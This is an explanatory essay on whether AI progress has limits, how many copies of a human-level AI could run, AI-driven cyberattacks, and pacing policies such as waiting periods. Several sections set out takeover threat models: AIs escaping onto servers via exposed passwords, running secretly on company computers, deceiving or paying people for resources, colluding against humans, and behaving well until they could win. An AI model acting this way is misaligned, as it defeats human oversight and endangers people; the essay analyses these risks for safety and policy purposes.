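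Mathematics now provides the best evidence that people were well below the ceiling. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and prove special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

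djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls the leading AI systems superhuman at solving open problems, and reports that AI, or people with a lot of help from AI, had solved dozens of them in the previous few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal models. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859.

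If mathematicians had been close to the limit of what any mind could discover, AI should have found little that they had missed, or needed an enormous amount of computing power to find it. Luck and mass trial and error can't explain much of what AI found, because only 21% of OpenAI's results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by checking one case after another. Most of the rest are general proofs.

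It is less clear that AI has had ideas that people couldn't have. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two completely different problems. He called the solutions deeply creative, but a person who knew the technique could in principle have found them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who studied the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers could find many new uses for them. So AI is much better than people at finding proofs, but the gap doesn't resemble the one between a person and a mouse, and we have no example yet of a proof that people can't understand.

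Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well, because AI can check its own work there. Ord suggests that in fields where no program can score the results, AI's performance may level off even with unlimited computing power.

Such a plateau would come from the design and training of today's models, which developers can change, not from a ceiling on intelligence. But if it lasted, AI could be far better than people at mathematics while being no better than them at work that is harder to score.

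## Could AI be dangerous without being smarter than humans?

If AI levelled off at about human ability in most fields, many people would feel safe. Their reasoning might go like this:

1. AI is dangerous only if it is far more intelligent than people.
2. It can get that intelligent only through runaway self-improvement.
3. Friction will prevent runaway self-improvement.
4. So AI isn't dangerous.

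Few writers make the whole argument, but some come close. Arifette and Dabert, two master's students writing for a hackathon at the École Normale Supérieure, argue that limits on computing power, energy and hardware make runaway self-improvement unlikely. They conclude that researchers should worry less about it and more about problems such as bias and misuse. But they also think it will be hard to give AI the right goals and to keep control of it, so they don't conclude that AI is safe.

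The second premise is doubtful, since steady progress could also take AI far beyond human abilities. The third depends on returns and bottlenecks that nobody has measured well. But even if both are true, the argument fails without the first premise.

The students Arifette and Dabert argue that greater intelligence needn't make AI harder to control. Their example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, which users manipulated into making racist remarks within hours. Today's chatbots are far more intelligent and also far more reliable. By the same reasoning, low intelligence doesn't make AI easy to control. Tay did little harm because all it could do was post messages. How dangerous an AI is depends on its goals and its power, and intelligence is only one source of power.

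### Which abilities would be enough?

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that people worry about superintelligence because they assume it would have whatever abilities it takes to seize control of the world. An AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it was worse than people at everything else. Sotala calls them "crucial capabilities" and focuses on three: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Kelly's objection that intelligence isn't a single scale doesn't remove this danger, because an AI would only need to be good at what it takes to do harm.

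How capable an AI would need to be to be dangerous depends on people's defences. An AI that could design a deadly virus would be less of a threat if governments could detect outbreaks early and produce vaccines within weeks. In some positions, human ability is enough. Anyone with the authority to launch a country's nuclear weapons could start a world war without being especially clever, and so could an AI, although people would first have to give it that authority.

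The threshold also depends on how much harm we have in mind. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a large enough lead in technology and other resources to take over the world. Sotala adds a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. An AI could reach this lower threshold long before it could win a war against humanity.

Sotala argues that competition between AIs could give such an AI a reason to act now rather than wait until it could win. Suppose an AI has a 3% chance of taking over now, but only a 1% chance next year, because a more capable rival will probably have acted by then. If it cares only about taking over, it should try now, even though it will almost certainly fail and may kill a great many people in the attempt. This assumes that the AI has nothing to gain from cooperating. If people could offer it something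 it valued, it would have much less reason to take a 3% chance.

Sotala says in the abstract of *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that dangerous capabilities could emerge anywhere between today's specialised systems and full superintelligence. He calls the scenarios disjunctive because any one of them would be enough for a disaster. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 1% chance each would make the total risk almost 10%, but these routes aren't independent, because most of them need an AI with harmful goals. If developers learned to give AI the goals they intended, they would close most of the routes at once. A long list of scenarios means that refuting one isn't enough to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is large.

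### Would a ceiling on intelligence limit the number of AIs?

A ceiling near human level wouldn't limit how many human-level AIs there could be. That depends on what each one costs.

The human brain suggests that the cost could fall a very long way. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or about $18 of electricity a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Since brains exist, the laws of physics must allow human-level intelligence to run on that little power. This puts an upper bound on how much human-level intelligence has to cost. Unlike a ceiling on intelligence, which makes AI less dangerous, a low bound on cost makes it more dangerous, because human-level AI could become extremely common.

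AI could be dangerous even if it never became smarter than humans. Suppose people are already at the limit of intelligence, as Kelly suggests they might be. Engineers might still learn to build machines that are as smart as a person and use no more electricity than a brain. One gigawatt would power 50 million of them.

AI may never match the brain's energy efficiency. A leading AI chip uses around 1,000 watts, as much as 50 brains, and large models run on many chips at once, though each group of chips can serve many users. The brain's 20 watts also leave out the roughly two decades it takes to raise and educate an adult. Training time matters less for AI, because a developer can train a model once and then copy it. The price of a given level of AI performance has also been falling about 13-fold a year, though nobody knows how long that will last.

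The table shows how many human-level AIs a company could run for $10 billion a year.

| Yearly cost of running one human-level AI | Number of AIs |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 million |
| $100,000 | 100,000 |
| $10 million | 1,000 |

If each AI cost $1,000, one company could have a workforce as large as a medium-sized country's, but at $10 million each, hardly anyone would use AI for work that people could do, and the danger from sheer numbers would mostly disappear. Permanently high costs would therefore protect against this danger better than a low ceiling on intelligence would.

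### How could human-level AI outperform people?

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which Sotala summarises:

- A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together greatly outperform any existing mind or organisation.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

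A ceiling near human level on the intelligence of each AI rules out only quality superintelligence. It still allows a very fast mind, or millions of minds working together. People who think that AI is dangerous only if it is far more intelligent than humans may be right if they count all three forms as more intelligent, but then the ceiling doesn't make us safe. If they count only quality, they have to explain why the other two forms couldn't be dangerous.

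Suppose an AI thinks 50 times as fast as a person and attacks a company whose managers need an hour to arrange a meeting. The AI could make a plan, see it fail and make a better one before the meeting started. It would lose much of this advantage whenever it had to wait for something slower, such as a delivery, a laboratory experiment or a reply from a person.

AIs could also share knowledge more easily than people can. As Second Thoughts points out, human teams often have to wait for the one member who understands some part of the project. A team of AIs could copy that member along with its memories. AIs also wouldn't get tired or ill. The essay's guess is that these advantages might make AIs several times as productive as equally intelligent people.

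Numbers can't always replace talent, however. The same essay gives the example of a weak programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as it needs and who takes twice as long over each step, so the project takes four times as long. In a large project, plans contain smaller plans, and the losses multiply at every level. The essay also reports that physicists think general relativity might have come much later without Einstein, although there were plenty of other physicists. Tadepalli similarly doubts that enough first-year students could replace a leading AI researcher. But even a million Einsteins would spend a lot of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results.

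This is a good objection to scenarios in which AIs of ordinary ability invent a revolutionary weapon, but a weaker one when the work is easy to divide. A million competent con artists could each talk to a different victim, and as many competent hackers could each attack a different company, without any of them having a brilliant idea. Governments and armies already get enormous power by organising people of mostly ordinary ability.

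Copies of one AI would also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the errors in a piece of code. If they miss errors independently, only 1% will get past both, but if they are copies with the same blind spots, 10% will. If one copy can't find a way into a computer network, another thousand copies may not find one either, and a trick that fools one copy may fool them all. Giving the copies different information or instructions would help, but probably not as much as using different minds.

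These shared weaknesses would make a population of AIs less capable than the same number of people, but would also make the AIs harder to supervise. If one copy had harmful goals, the others would probably have them too, so a company that used copies to check one another would be less safe than it thought. But the copies might not cooperate. For example, if each wanted above all to keep itself running, they would compete for the same chips.

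### How many copies could one developer run?

The chips that train a model can also run it, so we can estimate how many copies a developer could run as soon as training ends. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, and running the trained model takes about two.

Suppose a company trains a human-level model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days:

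1. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on one, so in the next 100 days the same chips could generate 45 trillion tokens.
2. If a person thinks at 10 tokens a second for eight hours a day, that makes 288,000 tokens a day, or 28.8 million in 100 days.
3. Dividing 45 trillion by 28.8 million gives the output of about 1.6 million people.

AIs can run day and night, so about 520,000 copies would be enough to produce this output. If the chips could generate tokens quickly enough, the company could instead run 5,200 copies that each ran 100 times as fast. The model's size doesn't change the result, because doubling the number of parameters doubles the computing power needed both to train the model and to run it.

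The result depends heavily on the other assumptions, especially that a token from the AI is as useful as a token of a skilled person's thought. Today's models often write thousands of tokens to solve a problem that an expert would solve with a few sentences of reasoning. If the AI needed ten times as many tokens as a person, the result would fall from 1.6 million to 160,000.

The figure of 10 tokens a second is also a guess. People speak at only three or four tokens a second, and nobody knows how to count the thinking they don't put into words. At four tokens a second, the answer would be 3.9 million people.

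The calculation also assumes that the chips work as efficiently in generation as in training, which they usually don't. In training, they can process many tokens at once because the whole text is already there. In generation, the model has to produce tokens one at a time, and the chips have to fetch its parameters from memory at every step, so they spend much of the time waiting. Running many conversations together helps, because the chips can fetch the parameters once for all of them, but generation may still use only a fraction of the chips' computing power. If generation were a fifth as efficient as training, the company would get the work of about 310,000 people.

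Finally, the calculation leaves out the computing power needed to read documents and keep track of long ones. It also assumes that the company uses all its chips to run copies, when it would want some of them to train its next model. The table shows the combined effect of several of these adjustments.

| Assumptions | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|
| The original calculation | 1.6 million |
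| Generation uses the chips a tenth as well as training | 160,000 |
| The AI also needs ten times as many tokens as a person | 16,000 |
| The company also keeps three-quarters of its chips for other work | 3,900 |

The highest figure is close to the "millions" that Chan and colleagues calculated for one leading developer. The lowest is about the size of an AI company's existing staff, which would be very useful to the company but would not threaten the world through numbers alone.

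Holden Karnofsky gets a far higher figure in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He calculates that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Adapting estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work.

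The two calculations use the same method but different figures for how much more computing power it takes to train an AI than to run it. In the first, training takes as much computing power as running one copy for 4.5 trillion seconds. In Karnofsky's, the figure is over 2,000 times larger. He was describing a simplified case in which human-level AI arrives around 2036. Models trained as they are today would give a much smaller population of AI copies.

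Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow after that. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, and they could find ways to run more copies on each chip, so he thinks there could soon be billions of them. This feedback loop is like the ones behind an intelligence explosion, and the same kinds of friction could slow it down. But friction wouldn't affect how many copies the company could run on the day it finished training.

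### What has cheap AI done for cyberattacks?

There is already some evidence that AI can do more harm because it is cheap than because it is highly intelligent. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents with hacking software. Security testers had developed much of that software to find weaknesses in their own systems.

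According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC found that these agents worked faster than human attackers without such tools, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run. But the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, and they gave attackers no abilities they couldn't have had already. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The attacks were also "noisy" and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

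An AI that is worse at hacking than a person can still do more damage if its attacks are cheap enough. Suppose a human hacker spends $1,000 on each target, succeeds once in 100 attempts and makes $50,000 from each success. With $100,000, the hacker can attack 100 targets and expects to succeed once, for a loss of $50,000. Now suppose an AI is only a tenth as likely to succeed but costs $10 a target. The same budget pays for 10,000 attacks. About ten of them succeed, which does ten times as much damage and makes a profit of $400,000.

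This also explains how old weaknesses can become more dangerous without new methods of attack. A company might have left a password exposed for years without harm because no one had looked for it. The NCSC says AI can find such weaknesses in minutes.

These attacks are evidence only about misuse, not about AIs with harmful goals of their own, because people chose to carry them out. The damage has also fallen far short of a global catastrophe. Security companies disagree about how much pressure they are under. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some blame AI for a rise in attacks that has left them unable to take on new clients.

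The finding also doesn't show that AI can only carry out simple attacks. The attackers relied largely on cheap models that anyone can download, or on illegally resold access to other models. On 1 December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a test of more advanced models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the hardest of AISI's simulated computer networks, and the institute hadn't deliberately left a way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the best result had been a break-in to a small, weakly defended network. AISI had turned off the safeguards meant to stop the Astra models from helping hackers, so the public versions may be less dangerous.

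AI has helped defenders too. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

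But attackers can use AI more freely. The NCSC's Dave Chismon gives two reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacking AI's success is easy to check, because it either gets in or doesn't, but it may never become clear whether a defending AI prevented anything. Mistakes also do defenders more harm, since a failed attack usually hurts the attacker little, while a badly chosen security fix could shut down the defender's company. Defenders therefore need a person to approve each important action, which removes much of AI's speed advantage.

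Chismon's reasons apply best to defending a network that is already in use. Software developers are in a better position because they can test a fix before they release it, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it. AI might help defenders more in the long run, once developers have dealt with the backlog of old flaws. In the meantime, attackers can succeed by finding just one company that hasn't installed the fix.

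### Could people just switch the AIs off?

Cyberattacks fall far short of a takeover. Karnofsky argues that human-level AIs could defeat humanity if they wanted to and cooperated with one another. He asks us to imagine a planet of highly skilled people, as numerous as we are and rapidly multiplying, who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about them even though they couldn't physically reach us, because they could earn money, recruit allies, develop weapons and take control of machines.

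The comparison leaves out an important weakness of AI. We couldn't switch off another planet, but AIs need electricity, buildings and chips, which people supply. Karnofsky replies that AIs could pay, deceive or threaten people into renting servers for them. AIs could also run secretly on a company's own computers while appearing to work for it. He thinks a fairly modest amount of property out of people's reach could house a huge population of AIs.

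Whether that is plausible depends on how much power each AI needs. If AIs were as efficient as brains, 520,000 of them would need about 10 megawatts, which is no more than a large factory uses. But the chips that train a leading model today use well over 100 megawatts, and someone would probably notice a secret data centre of that size. If AIs continued to need far more power than brains, it would be much harder for large numbers of them to hide.

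People could also keep the number of AIs small, but Karnofsky argues that this would be dangerous too, because the world's other computers would then be what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder". A single escaped AI could break into a few servers, copy itself and earn the money to rent many more. Escaping might not take superhuman skill. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, most of them by basic means such as using exposed passwords or keys. This doesn't show that they could have survived for long or set up a secret headquarters, which would be much harder.

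Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single AI could overpower the rest. Karnofsky thinks this fails if the AIs side with one another against people. AIs could easily communicate, but he doesn't show that systems with different developers and different goals would have enough in common to take such a risk together, and an AI might do better by reporting the plot than by joining it.

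Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover, but doubts they would be enough. He compares the AIs to a population on the edge of revolution, which mostly avoids attacking the government until it sees a real chance of winning. If he is right, a long period of good behaviour would be weak evidence of what the AIs would do once they could win.

Even after a successful takeover, AIs would depend on people for a while. Someone has to repair the power lines and run the chip factories, and until robots could do so, AIs that destroyed humanity would also destroy themselves. This dependence would give a sensible AI a strong reason to wait, but it offers less protection against an AI that planned badly, and none against people who used AI to make a biological weapon.

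People's dependence on AIs could also give the AIs more power. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways in which AIs might gain a decisive advantage over people, including a gradual increase in power. Companies that let AI make more decisions might earn more than those that didn't, so their rivals would have to do the same. As AI ran more of the economy, the pressure to hand over the rest would grow.

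People might still officially be in charge. Sotala imagines a company whose AI only gives advice, but whose advice has never been wrong. A manager who ignored it and failed would probably be fired, so the managers always follow it. The AI wouldn't have to be cleverer than the managers to gain this influence, as long as it was cheap, quick and reliable. Anyone could still switch it off, but if hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on the same kind of AI, doing so could itself be a catastrophe. If people then discovered that its goals differed from theirs, they might have no safe way to remove it.

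## What would each kind of limit change?

If AI improved slowly, people would have a better chance of discovering in time that an AI's goals differed from theirs. How fast AI improves and where it stops also affect whether one company or country could take control. The table compares four possibilities, and the evidence so far doesn't settle which is most likely.

| What happens to AI progress | Speed of change | Time to notice and correct mistakes | Leader's advantage over rivals | Could one project gain lasting dominance? |
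|---|---|---|---|---|
| It accelerates, and any ceiling is very distant | Keeps rising | Keeps shrinking | Keeps growing | Yes, if rivals can't copy its methods |
| It accelerates, then stops well above human level | Very fast, then close to zero | Very little, then plenty | Grows, then disappears | Only if the leader stops its rivals from catching up |
| It stays steady or slows, with no ceiling nearby | Steady or falling | Steady or growing | Steady or shrinking | Unlikely, unless the leader also has far more chips |
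| It stops near human level | Abilities stop changing, but copies can multiply | Plenty to study each AI, less to adapt to their numbers | Small in ability, possibly large in numbers | Only through control of chips or other resources |

People often disagree about policy because they have different rows of the table in mind. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the world. She suggests asking them to suppose that AI does all the intellectual work, and to estimate how much progress fields such as robotics and materials would then make each year, measured in years at the old human pace.

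### What is a six-month lead worth?

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. If AI capability doubles every six months, the leader's AI is always twice as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is always 64 times as capable. Ord therefore warns that recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all contest more likely.

If capability here means effective compute, a 64-fold lead is roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while customers might hardly notice a twofold lead.

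The same arithmetic applies to fixing mistakes. If researchers need six months to find and fix a dangerous behavior in an AI, their company may by then be using one that is 2 or 64 times as capable, depending on the pace of progress. Ord adds that bigger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI. With steady progress, an AI that could hack a badly defended hospital would probably arrive well before one that could hack a power grid, and the early attacks would give people a reason to prepare.

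If progress accelerated and then stopped well above human level, people would eventually have plenty of time to study AI. But the AI would be far more capable than they were, and it might already run much of the economy.

### Would one project pull away from the rest?

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky argue over whether an intelligence explosion would be local or widespread. Yudkowsky pictures "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team's AI that learns to rewrite itself and outgrows the rest of the world. He expected this to take weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions. Hanson agrees that growth could become much faster, but he expects it to be spread across many projects, because most innovation consists of small improvements by many people.

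Hanson's evidence is that the economy's growth rate has jumped three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that the pioneers' advantage was smaller each time. The first humans displaced nearly all their closest rivals. Farmers displaced theirs only partly. In places such as Europe and Bali, 20–50% of the later population came from the invading farmers and the rest from locals who had copied them. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little advantage over the rest of Western Europe. Hanson attributes this to better sharing of information and industrial countries' need for one another's goods.

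Three events are a small sample, and Yudkowsky objects that none of the later ones changed the human brain. Hanson's explanation is still useful for knowing what to look for in AI. Leaks, shared standards and common suppliers keep leads small. Leads are larger when success depends on a few design choices, or when the winner of one round gets more resources for the next.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about what to learn from Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted to build tools that helped his team build better tools. Hanson asks why a self-improving AI should take over the world when Engelbart's team lost most of its funding within a few years. Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools improved only a small part of the work, and that most of the progress his team relied on came from outside the team. If a team produces 1% of the progress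 it uses, a tool that makes the team 50% more productive speeds up total progress by only 0.5%.

This is a good answer, but it also makes the "brain in a basement" scenario less plausible, because a project can pull ahead of its rivals through its own improvements only if it produces most of its own progress. A leading AI company produces far more than 1% of its own progress, since it develops many of its training methods itself, but it buys its chips from suppliers that also serve its rivals.

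So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected, with several companies that have billions of dollars' worth of chips close together at the front. The transformer was the kind of big insight that Yudkowsky thought could put one team far ahead, but researchers at Google published it in 2017 and everyone else used it. Companies have since become more secretive, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show, so a discovery of the same size might give its owner a much longer lead today.

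Speed could also make a short lead matter more. Suppose one country develops AIs that think a thousand times as fast as people, one day before anyone else. By the time its rivals caught up, those AIs would have had the equivalent of about 2.7 years to think. Hanson points out that faster minds give nobody a local advantage if every team can run them equally cheaply. This applies only once every team has them, and a great deal could happen before then.

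### When is self-improvement the fastest route?

Even a company with secret methods might do better by trading with others than by working alone. Hoffman argues in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that self-improvement leads to a single dominant AI only if it is the AI's fastest way to progress. If an AI could improve faster by earning money and buying what it needed, its progress would depend on the wider economy, and its trading partners would benefit too.

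In Hoffman's model, an AI's intelligence depends on software, *S*, which it has to improve for itself, and hardware, *H*, which it can buy. Both contribute to a single quantity:

$$X = S^{\alpha}H^{\beta}$$

α measures how much software matters, and β how much hardware matters. The AI improves fastest if it puts a share α/(α + β) of its effort into its own software and the rest into earning money for hardware. If the two matter equally, it puts half its effort into each. If α is three times β, it puts three-quarters into software, and its progress looks much more like Yudkowsky's scenario. This share stays the same when chips get cheaper or the AI can earn more.

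Trade secrets matter a lot in the model. If companies shared or licensed their algorithms, anyone with enough money could put together a leading AI, and Hoffman thinks a single winner would be unlikely. But he also assumes that a project can buy hardware without affecting the price. When chips are scarce, the leader's purchases leave fewer for everyone else, so trade could increase the leader's advantage.

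### How does a ceiling let laggards catch up?

Suppose two companies start level and the ceiling is about 1,000 times their present capability. One begins to double its AI's capability every month, and the other does the same six months later. The leader reaches the ceiling after ten months, when its AI is 64 times as capable as its rival's. Its advantage then halves every month until the rival also reaches the ceiling, 16 months after the leader began.

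If the ceiling were four times the starting level, the leader could never be more than four times as capable as a rival still at that level, however fast it improved. A ceiling near human level would therefore protect against domination by one extremely intelligent AI, but not against domination by numbers, because a company with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies.

Companies that are behind also catch up only if they face the same limit as the leader. A company with fewer chips or worse training data might get stuck at a lower level.

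A temporary advantage could still decide the contest. In the example with the higher ceiling, the leader is at least ten times as capable as its rival for about nine months. Better methods won't keep it ahead once the rival discovers them, but it could use those months to buy up chips, win most of the customers or sabotage the rival's computers. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that takes over the internet's badly defended computers and then defends them against other AIs. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older talk, warns that a burst of progress might come just as AI gains extremely dangerous abilities.

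A large lead doesn't bring lasting dominance by itself. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A company with a nine-month lead might be just as restrained, or might not know that it had only nine months.

### Which policies depend on the type of limit?

Limits on chips are most effective if compute is the bottleneck. Suppose AI has multiplied a company's research labour by a hundred, and a new rule halves its compute for experiments. In the formula for research effort, with labour and compute weighted equally, effort falls by about 50% if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, but by only 5% if it is 2.

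A cap on all research compute would do more, because AI researchers also run on chips. If the company had half as many chips for experiments and AI researchers, its research effort would halve whatever the elasticity. But it could recover some of the loss by making its AI more efficient. Doubling the AI's efficiency would bring research effort back to 95% of its old level if the elasticity were 2, but leave it at about 50% if it were 0.5. So a cap could limit progress for a long time if compute is a bottleneck, but would mainly delay it if AI labour can replace compute.

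Rules on training matter less if the danger comes from many copies of an existing AI. A ban on training new models would not affect the copies already in use, and it might add to them by freeing the training chips to run more. Governments would get more protection from rules about who may run large numbers of AIs, what those AIs may control and how companies must monitor them. Preventing theft of a model's weights would also matter more, since a thief could run as many copies as their chips allowed.

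Many proposed rules let a company go ahead unless its AI fails a safety test. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes might work more slowly than expected. This criticism is strongest if progress is accelerating. If progress is steady, each model is only a little more capable than the last, so there is more room to stop. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable AI is safe, so auditors under pressure may approve it anyway. This second criticism applies however fast AI progresses.

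If the main worry is acceleration, regulators would benefit most from the reports of generation times that Ord suggests. He particularly wants them for pretraining and for post-training that rewards answers a computer can check. Falling generation times would suggest that the feedback loop was speeding up, while steady times would suggest that the fastest acceleration might be over. But it is hard to decide what counts as a generation when a company constantly updates its models.

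People could also impose a limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and raise the limits as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

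An agreed limit would let companies that are behind catch up, just as a natural limit would, but any company could break it and pull ahead. It would also need a good measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, another way of expressing loss, but a limit based on loss alone might have missed most of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

### Would a waiting period slow the feedback loop?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed limiting how fast AI advances instead of how capable it becomes. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for new laws.

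The main measure is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait (quoted in Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Anthropic will try a 14-day version. It also put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

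Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". It would work more like the delayed neutrons in the Chicago reactor, because it sets a minimum generation time, which rules out singular growth. The table shows how much longer each generation would take if research stopped completely during the waiting period.

| Generation time without the rule | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
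|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 104 days | 150 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 67 days |

Even a 14-day wait would triple the length of a one-week generation, but it would add only 16% to a 90-day one. The rule would therefore have little effect now and much more if the loop became dangerously fast. Amodei gives a similar reason for accepting such a short wait: it prevents "the tightest version" of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*).

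In reality, research wouldn't stop during the wait, because the company could keep using its previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the rule in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two".

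Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks, and Anthropic's pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates agree fairly well with Gould and Bostock's, but both sets come from the same forecasting model, so the agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

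The details of the rule also matter. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published before Amodei's proposal, suggests that a company file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, and use that version only for safety testing until the wait is over. The company could keep training it in the meantime. Stopping training as well could let untried improvements build up, which might make the next model a bigger jump. A version would have to wait if it was substantially more capable than the last one to complete a wait, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by making many small improvements.

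### What is the case against slowing AI down?

Some critics think a waiting period does far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Lifland supports a waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He thinks this would probably require an international agreement, since the United States isn't many years ahead of China.

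Others worry that a company or country that slows down alone could fall behind. If a company is two months ahead of a less careful rival, a 60-day wait could erase its lead. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A rule that applied to every company would solve part of this problem. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that more than 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies have asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

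Slower progress also delays new medicines and other benefits, and other ways to improve safety may delay them less. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research cuts the risk to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research improved on that by at most one percentage point.

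This is a serious argument for funding more safety research, but a weaker one against a long slowdown. Gan's model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it doesn't cover the slowdown of many years that Lifland has in mind. A 51% chance of catastrophe would also still be a strong reason to look for something better.

Finally, the feedback loop may be too weak to need slowing down. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to answer research questions from unpublished papers. They could set up experiments but did badly at the rest of the research, and often failed to recognise that an approach wasn't working. Salvaggio argues that progress on tasks a computer can check doesn't show that AI can direct its own improvement. If he is right, a waiting period would do little to improve safety, but it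 would also do a company little harm, because the company would lose only a few weeks' help from a model that still needed people to tell it what to try.
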